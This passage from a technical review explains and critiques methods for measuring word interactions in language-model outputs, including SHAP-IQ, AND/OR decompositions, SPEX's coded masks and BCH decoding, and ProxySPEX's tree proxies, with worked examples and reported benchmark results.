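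SHAP-IQ (Fumagalli et al., 2023) uses sampling instead. An interaction index is a weighted sum of the values f(S), and the weight depends only on the size of S and how many units it shares with the group. Every sampled mask can therefore improve the estimate for every group. SVARM-IQ (Kolpaczki et al., 2024) reduces the random error by sorting the masks into classes. For a given pair, it separates masks that keep both units, only the first, only the second, or neither, and divides these further by size. It averages f within each class and then combines the averages. Masks in the same class tend to have more similar outputs, so the averages converge with fewer samples.

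None of these estimators avoids listing the groups, and the list grows quickly:

| Units | Groups of up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 210 | 1,350 | 6,195 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 | 4,087,975 |

A regression without further assumptions needs at least as many masks as it has unknown scores. With 100 units and groups of up to three, that is at least 166,750 queries. The standard solution also uses a square matrix with a row for each group, which would take about 222 gigabytes. Sampling avoids the matrix but still has to update every score.

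When the list is long, random error also produces apparent interactions. If no group of up to three units interacted and the errors were normally distributed, about 450 of 166,750 estimates would still lie more than three standard errors from zero, and someone looking for the strongest interactions would find these first.

Kang and colleagues' limit of around 20 units for such methods is therefore a rule of thumb. Searching pairs alone is manageable well beyond 20 units, while searching groups of three or four becomes impractical soon after 20.

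### Splitting the output into AND and OR parts

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University takes another approach: it picks a few words, runs the model on every possible mask of those words, and looks for the shortest description of the results. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, give a complete recipe, building on earlier work from the group:

1. Pick ten words from the prompt. In longer prompts, first exclude words with little meaning of their own, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions. All words not picked stay in place as a fixed background.
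2. Run the model on all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 masked versions. The value f is the log-odds of one particular next token.
3. Write f as the sum of two functions, f_and(S) = ½f(S) + γ(S) and f_or(S) = ½f(S) − γ(S), where γ(S) can be any number for each mask. Compute AND interactions from the first function and OR interactions from the second.
4. Adjust all the γ values to make the total Σ|AND(T)| + Σ|OR(T)| as small as possible.
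5. Keep the interactions whose size exceeds a threshold.

The two functions add up to f for any values of γ, so step 4 can choose those values freely. Minimizing a sum of absolute values tends to push many terms to exactly zero, which is why statisticians use the same penalty to select variables in regression. Lou and colleagues also allow for noise in each output, up to 1% of the difference in f between the full text and the fully masked one. The optimization takes 30 to 60 seconds per prompt on an ordinary processor.

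With the split, the redundant pair "superb" and "wonderful" can be represented by one OR interaction of size 2 instead of three AND interactions with a total size of 6. The optimization therefore moves everything into the OR part.

The split is less clear for "never" and "fails". In the first table of this report, f was 1 with neither word, −1 with "never", −2 with "fails" and 3 with both. These are three exact descriptions of those four values:

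| Description | AND, "never" | AND, "fails" | AND, both | OR, both | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND only | −2 | −3 | 7 | 0 | 12 |
| Split A | 0 | −1 | 5 | −2 | 8 |
| Split B | 1 | 0 | 4 | −3 | 8 |

The smallest possible total is 8, and A, B and every split between them reach it. The procedure has no rule for choosing among them, so the answer can depend on where the optimizer starts. "Never" has no effect of its own in split A and counts as praise in split B, although adding it alone lowers f by 2. The pair has a strong positive interaction in every row, so that finding is reliable, but the exact size of an interaction and the sign of a small one are not. The optimization also hasn't shortened this description, since each row has three non-zero entries.

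### How few interactions are enough

The full set of interactions reproduces f for any model, so an analyst has to discard most of them and see how well the rest predict the 2ⁿ outputs.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* does this for multiple-choice questions. One question asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. It has nine words and the answer options add four more, giving 2¹³ = 8,192 masks and 16,384 interactions across the two types. The paper plots the model's outputs next to predictions from only the top 3% or 5% of interactions. It describes the remaining error as "minimal" but doesn't quantify it.

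For this question, 3% would be about 490 interactions. Because there are two types of interaction, this is 6% of the number of outputs, or roughly one interaction for every seventeen outputs. That is a real compression if the fit is good, but some of the fit would appear by chance. In a table of purely random outputs, the largest 6% of the Fourier coefficients would already give an R² of about 0.32. A stated R² would therefore be more informative than a plot.

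Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, a paper on supervised fine-tuning, define a normalized error:

error(S) = [predicted f(S) − f(S)] / |f(full text) − f(none)|

Their error histograms for four combinations of model and dataset are concentrated around zero. This is impressive only if the prediction uses few interactions, because keeping all of them guarantees an error of at most 0.01 under the noise allowance in the recipe above. Zhang and colleagues and Lou and colleagues both put the usual number at 50 to 150 per prompt. For ten words, that is about 2% to 7% of the 2,046 possible AND and OR interactions.

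Lou and colleagues also plotted all interactions in order of size, using 20 prompts for each of twelve combinations of model and dataset. Every curve drops sharply and then stays close to zero. The method makes the drop look steeper, because the optimization has already shrunk the interactions as far as it can and because the plots pool all 20 prompts and divide by the largest interaction among them. One prompt with an unusually strong interaction would therefore make all the others look negligible.

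Random outputs would also produce a falling curve, at least before the optimization, because the AND interactions of larger groups accumulate more random error. Running the same procedure on shuffled outputs would show how much of the drop comes from the model.

Wang and colleagues found an exception to the general picture when they studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger one. For one sample text, they describe the student's interactions before distillation as having a "relatively flat and uniform distribution". After distillation, most of the interactions were close to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't have the same effect. Across all their texts, too, the distilled models had sparser interactions than the others. Sparsity therefore depends on the model, so an analyst can't assume it. Part of the difference from Lou and colleagues' results may come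 from the method, because Wang and colleagues define their measures on one AND interaction per group, 2ⁿ − 1 in all, rather than on both types.

Even a very good fit only describes how the model responds to masked text. In the study of multiple-choice questions, the placeholder for many of the Qwen models was the end-of-document token. A model that reads this token in the middle of a question may treat the words before it as unrelated to the words after it. The interactions would capture that reaction as accurately as they capture the effect of the missing words.

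### A theorem about sparsity, and its three conditions

Researchers in this line of work also cite a mathematical reason to expect few interactions. In 2024, Ren, Gao, Shen and Zhang proved in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives in DNNs* that a network has only a small number of sizeable interactions if it meets three conditions. Two of them concern the average response

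ū(m) = average of f(S) − f(none) over all masks that keep exactly m units

As Zhang and colleagues restate them, the conditions are:

1. Interactions of more than M units are all zero, for some limit M.
2. The average response never falls as the number of kept units rises: ū(m′) ≤ ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.
3. The average response doesn't collapse when units are hidden: ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) for some constant p > 0.

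For example, when p = 1, the third condition requires masks that keep half the units to preserve at least half of the full response on average.

In a short text, the first condition doesn't reduce the number of interactions by much. With ten words and M = 5, it still allows 637 of the 1,023 possible AND interactions, so most of the reduction has to come from the other two conditions.

Zhang and colleagues say the conditions are common and give a reason for each. They write that very high-order interactions usually reflect overfitting, and that a well-trained network should be more confident when it sees more of the input. Their reason for the third condition is that networks in practice often have to classify masked or partly hidden inputs and learn to rely on what remains visible. This reason is convincing for photographs, where one object often blocks another, but less so for language models,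 which rarely see ordinary sentences with random words missing.

Ordinary language can also easily break the conditions. In the invented table for "never", "fails" and "impress", the average response is −0.33 with one word kept, −1 with two and 3 with all three. It falls before it rises, which violates the second condition, and no value of p can satisfy the third. The cause is negation, since "never" and "fails" each lower the score until they appear together. The same could happen in any text where some words move the score in the wrong direction until another word corrects it.

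Four constructed cases show how the conditions relate to actual sparsity:

| Case | Conditions broken | Non-zero AND interactions |
|---|---|---|
| "Never", "fails", "impress" | 2, 3 | 7 of 7 |
| Ten negations, each of which reverses the answer | 1, 2, 3 | 1,023 of 1,023 |
| An answer that needs six particular words out of ten | 3 | 1 of 1,023 |
| Ten words with balanced positive and negative interactions | none | 592 of 1,023 |

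The second case represents tasks such as evaluating a statement nested in many layers of "it is not true that". If f is 1 when an odd number of negations remain and 0 otherwise, a group of t negations has an AND interaction of size 2^(t − 1), so every group contributes and the largest contributes most. Yet a single parity pattern describes the same function, apart from a constant. A model can therefore require many AND interactions to describe but only a few Fourier coefficients.

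In the third case, f is 1 if all six words are present and 0 otherwise. A sum of six numbers behaves this way, because the answer can't be worked out if any number is missing. The function breaks the third condition, because the average response is zero whenever five or fewer words remain, but it consists of exactly one interaction. The conditions are sufficient for sparsity but not necessary, so a function that breaks one can still be sparse.

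The fourth case is a more serious problem for using the theorem as a guarantee. Suppose each of ten words adds 1 to f. Half of the groups of each size from three to five words also add 1 when all their words are present, and the other half subtract 1. The positive and negative effects cancel in every average, so ū(m) = m and all three conditions hold with M = 5 and p = 1. But 592 interactions of equal size remain. Any useful limit on the number of interactions must therefore also depend on how much they cancel. This matters in practice because Lou and colleagues found heavy cancellation among the interactions that appeared in only one of two models.

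After presenting the theorem, both Lou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measure sparsity but don't test the theorem's conditions. Checking the second and third conditions would require no extra model runs, because the procedure already runs the model on every mask. The analyst only has to average the outputs for each number of words kept.

### What choosing the words conceals

The number of possible masks doubles with each added word and exceeds a million at 20 words, so an analyst with a longer prompt must leave most of its words in the background. Which few words the analyst chooses to mask affects the result in several ways.

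The most obvious loss is coverage, since ten words from a 100-word prompt form only 45 of its 4,950 pairs, or less than 1%. Lou and colleagues chose their ten words at random from the prompt's meaningful words, so a second draw could produce different interactions.

Background words also change the interactions among the words that remain. If B is the set of words that always stay, the procedure measures

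measured AND(T) = Σ AND(T ∪ R), summed over all subsets R of B

In the three-word table, "never" and "fails" have an AND interaction of 4, and all three words together have one of 5. If "impress" is in the background, the analyst finds a two-word interaction of 4 + 5 = 9 and can't tell from the result that part of it depends on "impress". With 90 words in the background, each apparent pair may combine effects from an enormous number of larger groups. Fixing the background therefore makes interactions appear to involve fewer words than they do. It can also make them look sparser, because separate effects are added together or cancel.

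*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* includes an example of how much the background can matter. In the question about animals and eggs, the interaction between the words "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06 after a small change to the format of the template, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". The template was part of the background, so its words do not appear in any interaction.

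The multiple-choice experiments revealed this interaction only because they masked every word of the question. For open-ended instructions, the same paper left out the words on its stop-word list, which includes "not", and merged some of the remaining words into phrases. An instruction to pick out bald characters from *The X-Files* became thirteen units, including "Walter Skinner" and "bald or balding". Treating a name as one unit is sensible, but treating "bald or balding" as one unit hides a possible OR interaction between "bald" and "balding", which provide the same information.

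The paper cites earlier work from Zhang's group for the claim that choosing words this way does little harm to faithfulness, meaning how well a surrogate predicts f over masks of the chosen words. A surrogate can predict f perfectly over these masks and still miss interactions that involve other words, because the masks never hide those words.

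## Recovering interactions among hundreds of tokens with coded masks

SPEX masks every unit of a long text, so the analyst doesn't have to pick ten words and leave the rest in the background. Kang and colleagues, who presented it at the ICML conference in 2025, choose the masks so that the outputs show which groups have large effects, without listing every possible group. SPEX estimates Fourier coefficients, which the conversion formulas given earlier turn into AND, Banzhaf or Shapley scores.

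The method assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and that these belong to small groups. The sparsity theorem in the previous section concerns AND interactions, so it doesn't guarantee either assumption.

### Adding coefficients into bins

Write each mask as a row of digits, with 1 for a kept unit and 0 for a hidden one. To add two masks, put a 1 wherever exactly one of them has a 1. SPEX draws b random masks, or hashing rows, and runs the model on every mask that adding some of them can produce, including the all-zero mask. A Fourier transform of the 2ᵇ outputs then gives 2ᵇ numbers, called bins:

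bin(j) = Σ F(T), summed over all groups T with overlap pattern j

The overlap pattern has one digit per hashing row. The digit is 1 if T shares an odd number of units with that row and 0 if it shares an even number. With 100 units and b = 8, each of the 256 bins adds up about 5 × 10²⁷ coefficients. The sum is informative only because nearly all of these coefficients are close to zero. If a bin contains only one large coefficient, the sum is roughly equal to it.

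In a small example, a text has four units and only two non-zero coefficients, F({1,2}) = 3 and F({4}) = −1. The hashing rows are 1010 and 0111.

| Rows added | Mask | Units kept | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0000 | none | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 1010 | 1010 | 1, 3 | −3 − 1 = −4 |
| 0111 | 0111 | 2, 3, 4 | −3 + 1 = −2 |
| both | 1101 | 1, 2, 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |

The group {1,2} shares one unit with each row, so it falls in bin 11. The group {4} shares no unit with 1010 and one with 0111, so it falls in bin 01. The transform gives (2 + 4 + 2 + 4)/4 = 3 for bin 11, (2 − 4 + 2 − 4)/4 = −1 for bin 01, and 0 for the other two bins.

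### Reading a group from its signs

The 3 in bin 11 could belong to {3}, {1,2}, {1,4} or {2,3,4}, which all have the same overlap pattern. To find out which, SPEX shifts the masks by switching certain units in every mask from kept to hidden or hidden to kept. Switching unit 1 reverses the sign of F(T) for every group that contains unit 1 and leaves all other coefficients unchanged.

| Unit switched | Bin 11 | Bin 01 |
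|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |

The sign in bin 11 changes for units 1 and 2, so the coefficient belongs to {1,2}. In bin 01, the sign changes only for unit 4.

With four units, this takes no fewer queries than testing every mask. Five versions of four masks make 20 queries, which cover all 16 possible masks. Longer texts need fewer queries than there are masks, because the number of bins SPEX needs depends on how many coefficients are large rather than on the length of the text.

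### When two groups share a bin

A third coefficient, F({3}) = 1, would also fall in bin 11 and change its five values to 4, −2, −2, 2 and 4. A single coefficient would give values of the same size in every row, so the varying sizes indicate a collision. The signs still identify {1,2}, because 3 is larger than 1. But undoing the sign changes and averaging the four shifted values gives an estimate of 2.5 instead of 3. If both coefficients were 3, the values would be 6, 0, 0, 0 and 6, and three of the signs would be unreadable.

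SPEX resolves collisions by repeating the procedure with other hashing rows. With the rows 0010 and 1001, {3} is alone in bin 10, while {1,2} and {4} share bin 01. Once SPEX identifies {3}, it can subtract that coefficient's values (1, 1, 1, −1 and 1) from the original bin 11. This leaves 3, −3, −3, 3 and 3, which is the pattern of {1,2} alone.

Kang and colleagues use C = 3 sets of hashing rows with b = 8, or 768 bins in total. If 100 large coefficients fell into the bins at random, each would have a 68% chance of being alone in its bin in any one set and a 97% chance of being alone in at least one of the three, before SPEX subtracts anything.

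### Fewer shifts with an error-correcting code

Switching one unit at a time would take 1,000 shifts for a text of 1,000 units. If every group had only one unit, far fewer shifts would be enough. An analyst could number 100 units in seven-digit binary and have each shift switch all the units with a 1 in a particular place. The sign would change only in the shifts where the unit's number has a 1, so the seven results would give that number. This fails for pairs, because units 3 (011) and 5 (101) together produce 110, the pattern for unit 6.

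BCH codes, a family of error-correcting codes, avoid such mix-ups by using more shifts. With about t log n shifts, every group of up to t units has its own sign pattern. Kang and colleagues set t = 5 because most of the large coefficients they found involved fewer than five units. Their design needs 40 shifts for a text of 93 to 215 units and 55 for a text of 974 to 1,992 units.

Normally, the sender of a BCH-coded message transmits data followed by check digits computed from it, and the receiver can correct up to t wrong digits. SPEX treats the group, written as a row of 0s and 1s, as the data and the sign changes as the check digits. It observes only the check digits, so it fills in the data with zeros. For a group of two units, exactly two data digits are then wrong, and the decoder corrects them as if they were transmission errors. The positions of the corrected digits show which units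 are in the group.

Smaller coefficients in the same bin can also reverse some of the signs, and these errors count towards the same limit. SPEX is certain to decode a group if

wrong signs + units in the group ≤ t

With t = 5, recovery is guaranteed for a pair with up to three wrong signs, a group of three with up to two, and a group of five with none. Larger groups have no guarantee. SPEX reads each sign by comparing a shifted value with the unshifted one, so if interference reverses the unshifted value, all the signs come out wrong.

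The condition treats all signs as equally reliable, although the sign of a value close to zero is unreliable. Kang and colleagues therefore also use a "soft" decoder, which tries several likely sign patterns in turn and can succeed with more than t errors. The software library shapiq, which now includes SPEX, uses soft decoding and t = 5 by default. Its default maximum order is 2, so users have to raise it to find larger interactions.

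### The full procedure

1. Draw the three sets of hashing rows, combine them with the BCH shifts, and run the model on every resulting mask. This takes between about 16,000 and 43,000 runs, depending on the length of the text.
2. Apply the Fourier transform to get the bins.
3. Decode every bin. Reject a decoded group if its overlap pattern doesn't match the bin or if its sign pattern correlates too weakly with the bin's values.
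4. Estimate F(T) by undoing the sign changes and averaging the bin's values. If several sets of rows reveal the same group, average their estimates.
5. Subtract the estimate from the group's bin in all three sets.
6. Decode the changed bins again, and continue until no bin reveals anything new.

This back-and-forth between bins and coefficients is called message passing. The overlap check in step 3 is strict, since a wrong group chosen at random has only a 1 in 256 chance of matching its bin.

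Much of this existed before SPEX. Kang and colleagues started from *SPRIGHT* (2015), a noise-tolerant sparse Fourier algorithm whose guarantee assumes that the large coefficients belong to random groups. *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (2020) lists an algorithm from 2019 that needs on the order of kd log n queries to find k coefficients of groups with up to d units. The BCH shifts are new, but SPEX's main advance is that it works on real language models. The original SPRIGHT algorithm failed on every problem in the SPEX paper. Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis to future work, so their recovery condition covers a single bin and doesn't guarantee that the whole procedure succeeds.

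### Why SPEX doesn't search for AND interactions directly

An earlier algorithm from the same group, the sparse Möbius transform, did search for them. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Learning to Understand*, with the example sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". A BERT sentiment model scored the sentence +0.98, and −0.96 with "never" masked.

The 2024 algorithm also sorts coefficients into bins, but it identifies them by hiding a set of units in all the masks. An AND interaction disappears from its bin if it includes any hidden unit and stays otherwise. Working out which units an interaction includes from these yes-or-no results is called group testing. The statistician Robert Dorfman first described it as a way to screen soldiers for syphilis by testing pooled blood samples. In simulations with 1,000 units and 100 non-zero interactions, the algorithm recovered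 all the interactions from 10⁻²⁹⁴ percent of the possible masks.

Real models also have many small interactions, which act as noise. As with single interactions, this noise accumulates in AND bins and averages out in Fourier bins. With b = 8, an independent error of typical size σ in each output becomes as much as 16σ in an AND bin but only σ/16 in a Fourier bin. The noise theorem in *Learning to Understand* doesn't cover this amplification, because it assumes noise of a fixed size in the bins rather than in the outputs. According to Kang and colleagues, the earlier algorithm fails in practice because AND bins amplify noise.

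Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, point out that a single AND interaction of d units has 2ᵈ non-zero Fourier coefficients. For example, an AND interaction of size 8 among three units becomes eight coefficients of size 1, each harder to find than the original interaction.

The Fourier description still seems compact on real models. *Learning to Understand* needed a few thousand AND interactions to describe models with about 20 inputs almost perfectly. SPEX used an average of 209 Fourier coefficients to reach an R² of 0.97 on reviews of 16 to 31 words. The models and texts differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

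### Predicting the output on new masks

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, 20 in each of eight length groups, and on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP. DistilBERT classified the reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the questions. The units were sentences for HotpotQA and words for DROP and the film reviews.

The researchers measured R² on 10,000 random masks per text. In the table below, "best single-unit method" is the better of LIME and the Banzhaf value. "Best exhaustive method" is Faith-Banzhaf at the highest order they could run. Faith-Banzhaf is the version of Faith-Shap that weights all masks equally.

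| Data | Units | SPEX | Best single-unit method | Best exhaustive method | Coefficients in SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 370 |
| | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 209 |
| | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 150 |
| | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | – | 118 |
| | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | – | 114 |
| | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | – | 100 |
| | 512–1,013 | 0.73 | 0.61 | – | 86 |
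| | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – | 82 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 108 |
| | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 96 |
| | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 79 |
| | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – | 73 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 77 |
| | 64–127 | 0.51 | 0.30 | – | 56 |
| | 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | – | 59 |
| | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – | 57 |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – | 36 |

SPEX beat the single-unit methods in every row, but its lead ranged from 0.04 on DROP paragraphs of 256 to 511 words to 0.49 on the shortest HotpotQA texts. On texts short enough for exhaustive methods, it did about as well as they did and sometimes slightly worse, but it also works on texts too long for them. For short texts, Kang and colleagues suggest skipping the coded masks and using a penalized regression to fit parity patterns for all small groups. They report that this usually predicts better than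 Faith-Banzhaf or Faith-Shap.

SPEX's perfect score on the shortest reviews is weak evidence of its ability to search. For a text of up to 14 words, the design requires more queries than there are possible masks, so SPEX has already queried most of the test masks.

The results are more impressive for reviews of more than 1,000 words, where 82 coefficients predicted the output better than a score for every word. Kang and colleagues report that SPEX uses about 4 × 10⁻³⁰² of the possible coefficients on these reviews, but any short explanation of a long text would use a similarly tiny share.

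The number of recovered coefficients falls from 370 to 82 as the reviews get longer, probably because each effect becomes smaller relative to the total and more effects are lost in the interference within the bins. The falling R² fits this explanation. It seems unlikely that DistilBERT combines words in fewer ways in a long review than in a short one.

Performance also depends on the number of masks. Reducing b from 8 to 4 cuts this number by a factor of 16, and Kang and colleagues found that SPEX still often beat linear and pairwise models. Butler and colleagues obtained less favourable results on similar datasets, where SPEX was competitive with LASSO (a linear regression with a penalty that removes weak terms) only at the larger mask counts they tested. Their largest count would be about 5,300 masks for 100 units, roughly a sixth of what SPEX uses at b = 8.

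### Removing units, and running time

A surrogate should also identify the units that matter most. In the removal test, each method chooses r units whose removal should change the output most according to its own surrogate. The researchers then mask those units and measure the actual change:

Rem(r) = |f(full text) − f(r units masked)| / |f(full text)|

On texts of 32 to 63 units, SPEX did about as well as pairwise methods on reviews and better than all other methods on HotpotQA and DROP. On texts of 64 to 127 units, it beat single-unit methods, the only feasible alternatives at that length, on all three datasets.

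Some of these wins are less meaningful because the removals barely changed the measured score. The scales on a conference poster by Kang and colleagues show that masking three to seven words typically changed the review logit by about as much as its original value or more, but the scales for HotpotQA and DROP stop at 0.7% and 1.4%. This is surprisingly little for HotpotQA, where seven sentences could include every fact the answer needs. SPEX may still rank the sentences better than other methods.

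On reviews, the running time of exhaustive methods rose steeply with length, while Kang and colleagues saw no increase for SPEX. They predict from their analysis that SPEX's processing time grows slightly faster than the number of units, so the flat curve probably reflects fixed overhead. The Shapley-Taylor index performed worst. Its estimates didn't finish within 30 minutes on HotpotQA or DROP, and on reviews of 16 to 31 words its third-order version had an average R² of −711.

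### Finding the sentences people marked

HotpotQA comes with human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question, so it offers a check that doesn't depend on masking. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method and computed the average share of labelled sentences in them:

Recovery@10 = (1/10) Σ |labelled sentences in Tᵢ| / |Tᵢ|, summed over the ten strongest groups Tᵢ

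If sentences 4 and 9 have labels, then {4}, {9} and {4,9} each score 1, while {4,12} scores ½. Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with the third-order versions of Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap, because no question needs more than three sentences. According to their poster, SPEX led by 8.8 percentage points with 1,344 masks, 9.2 with 5,376 and 6.2 with 21,504. These mask counts match SPEX's design for texts of 12 to 36 sentences, so the comparison seems to cover only the shorter texts.

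The poster's scale for the recovery rate reaches only about 30%, so most of the sentences in the top ten interactions had no label. If a text has two labelled sentences, the highest possible average over ten groups is about 77%, because only three groups can be formed without including an unlabelled sentence. Random groups would average 10% in a text with two labelled sentences out of 20.

The formula also doesn't test whether the labelled sentences interact. The groups {4} and {9} score as highly as {4,9}, so a method could do well by finding important single sentences. A low score is ambiguous too, because the model may not have used the sentences that people consider necessary.

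In one example, a question asks which day of the week a magazine comes out, identifying the magazine only as the one that nominated the actor George Rainsford for an award in 2017. The answer comes from combining one sentence that connects him to the TV Choice Awards, another that describes *TV Choice* as a weekly magazine, and a third that says it goes on sale every Tuesday. The strongest third-order interaction that SPEX found consisted of exactly these three sentences, out of 341,376 possible groups of three in the 128-sentence text. Kang and colleagues chose the example, so it shows that SPEX can find such a combination, but not how often it does.

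### Fixed masks and dense functions

SPEX chooses all its masks before seeing any outputs, so the model can process them in parallel, but SPEX can't use early results to concentrate on promising groups. Kang and colleagues suggest adaptive masks as future work, and Erginbas and colleagues later developed an adaptive algorithm for AND interactions. The algorithm starts with the sum of all interactions, then hides some units to separate the interactions that involve them from those that don't. It drops any part whose sum is zero and keeps dividing the rest. To find s interactions of up to d units, it needs on the order of s·d·log(n/d) queries. It doesn't need the 2ᵈ coefficients that a Fourier method would need for each interaction.

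The evidence for this algorithm so far comes from simulations on networks derived from logic circuits and metabolism. The algorithm assumes that empty parts add up to exactly zero and that real interactions never cancel out. In a language model, many small effects would make almost every part non-zero, so the algorithm would have to tolerate noise before it could replace SPEX.

SPEX can fail when the Fourier coefficients aren't sparse, even if the model's behaviour is simple to describe. Suppose an answer requires ten facts at once, so that f is 1 when all ten are present and 0 otherwise. This is a single AND interaction, but it has 1,024 Fourier coefficients of equal size. With 256 bins in each set, each bin would hold about four of them, and none would dominate its bin.

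An analyst can tell from a low R² on new masks that something is missing, but can't tell what it is. On DROP paragraphs of 256 to 511 words, SPEX left about half of the variation unexplained. The unexplained half could be many small effects, or a few large groups that SPEX couldn't decode.

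## Cutting the number of queries

SPEX runs the model about 30,000 times to explain a 100-unit text. This is practical for a small classifier but slow and expensive for an LLM. ProxySPEX (Butler et al., NeurIPS 2025) needs fewer runs and uses random masks instead of coded ones. It trains a conventional machine-learning model, the proxy, to predict the LLM's output from the mask alone. The proxy is simple enough for an analyst to calculate its interactions exactly, without running the LLM again.

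### Fitting trees to the outputs

The proxy is a sum of decision trees, which have nothing to do with phrase trees. A decision tree checks one unit at a time, takes one branch if the unit is hidden and the other if it stays, and predicts the number at the end of the path, called a leaf. Gradient boosting builds hundreds or thousands of these trees in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones leave. ProxySPEX has five steps:

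1. Draw random masks, in which each unit has an even chance of staying, and run the LLM on all of them.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. Cross-validation, which tests each setting on masks left out of the fit, chooses the depth of the trees, their number (500 to 5,000) and the learning rate.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees.
4. Keep only the largest coefficients. On film reviews and captioned photographs, about 200 predicted the output as well as the full set did.
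5. Optionally, run a regression of the LLM's outputs on the parity patterns of the remaining groups, and use the new coefficients if they lower the cross-validation error.

Step 3 uses an exact rule that works upwards from the leaves. A leaf has one coefficient, its own value, which belongs to the empty group. Where a tree branches on unit i, every group T in the branches below produces two coefficients:

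F(T) = ½[F_hidden(T) + F_kept(T)]

F(T and i) = ½[F_hidden(T) − F_kept(T)]

F_hidden and F_kept are the coefficients of the branches where unit i is hidden and kept, respectively, and a missing coefficient counts as 0.

Take a tree that first checks "never" and predicts 0 if it is hidden. If "never" stays, the tree checks "fails" and predicts −1 if that word is hidden and 1 if it stays. At "fails", the rule gives ½(−1 + 1) = 0 for the empty group and ½(−1 − 1) = −1 for {fails}. At "never", the hidden branch contains only zeros, so the results are:

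- F({fails}) = ½(0 − 1) = −0.5
- F({never, fails}) = ½(0 + 1) = 0.5
- 0 for {never} and for the empty group

When both words are kept, the pattern for {fails} is −1 and the pattern for the pair is +1, so the prediction is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the correct value. The conversion formula for AND interactions gives the pair an interaction of 4 × 0.5 = 2.

ProxySPEX computes the proxy's coefficients by adding up those of its trees. In a tree of depth d, each leaf contributes to at most 2ᵈ groups and there are at most 2ᵈ leaves, so the tree produces at most 4ᵈ coefficients. This limit is 1,024 at depth 5 and over a million at depth 10.

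### Why the trees need a hierarchy

A tree-growing algorithm is greedy: at each step it picks the check that most reduces the error immediately. In the example above, it would check "fails" first, because this separates an average of −0.5 from one of 0.5, while f averages 0 whether "never" stays or not. Checking "never" next completes the function. The coefficients are the same in either order. But the first check reduces the error only because "fails" has a non-zero coefficient of its own. If only the pair had a non-zero coefficient, checking either word alone wouldn't reduce the error, so the algorithm would have no basis for choosing either word first.

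ProxySPEX therefore depends on a hierarchy of interactions, in which the smaller subsets of a strong interaction are strong too. Butler and colleagues measure this with the direct subset rate. They list the groups with the k largest Fourier coefficients. For each group, they remove one unit at a time and calculate the share of the resulting smaller groups that are also on the list. The rate is the average of these shares. If the list contains the empty group, {1}, {2} and {1,3}, the share is ½ for {1,3}, because {3} is missing, and 1 for each of the others, so the rate is 7/8.

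They took 20 samples each from film reviews and an image-captioning task, and ran SPEX with enough masks to reach an R² above 0.9. The rate stayed above 80% for every k they plotted. Nearly 100% of the groups also passed a looser test, which requires that a group can be built from the empty group one unit at a time, with every intermediate group on the list. The share passing a stricter test, which requires every subset to be on the list, fell somewhat as k grew.

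The direct subset rate is a generous measure. In the example, it reaches 7/8 even though the only interaction on the list is missing one of its two members, because single units count in full whenever the list includes the empty group. The models tested were DistilBERT and CLIP, which matches images with captions, and neither generates text. The evidence for generative LLMs, that trees predict their outputs well, is indirect.

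Still, we should expect some hierarchy. A single AND interaction gives all subsets of its units Fourier coefficients of the same size. An OR interaction of two or more units does too, except that the empty subset's coefficient is larger. A model that combines words mainly in these two ways will have a high subset rate almost automatically.

Butler and colleagues also built a function without any hierarchy. They drew ten random groups of five units, gave each group a random coefficient between −1 and 1, and set all other coefficients to zero. Gradient-boosted trees did poorly on it. With a parity pattern of five units, knowing any four doesn't help predict the output, so a greedy algorithm's fit doesn't improve until it has checked all five. The trees did far better than the other proxies when the function also had random coefficients for all the subsets of the ten groups, even though this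 raised the number of coefficients from ten to as many as 311.

SPEX suits this case because it doesn't need the subsets and has plenty of bins for ten coefficients. In real text, the most likely example is a statement nested in several layers of negation.

Interactions among large groups are also hard to recover because random masks rarely keep the whole group. If an answer depends on ten facts at once, the interaction is perfectly hierarchical, but only one random mask in 1,024 keeps all ten. A sample of 1,300 masks would contain about one example of the effect, too few for any proxy to learn it.

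### Results against LASSO and SPEX

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with LASSO, the additive regression that drops weak terms. They used 20 film reviews of 256 to 512 words, 50 HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences, 50 DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, and 50 captioned photographs. The main text lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the model for HotpotQA and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the model for DROP. The appendix lists Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for both, so it's unclear whether the question-answering results come from a model with 8 billion parameters or one with 3 billion.

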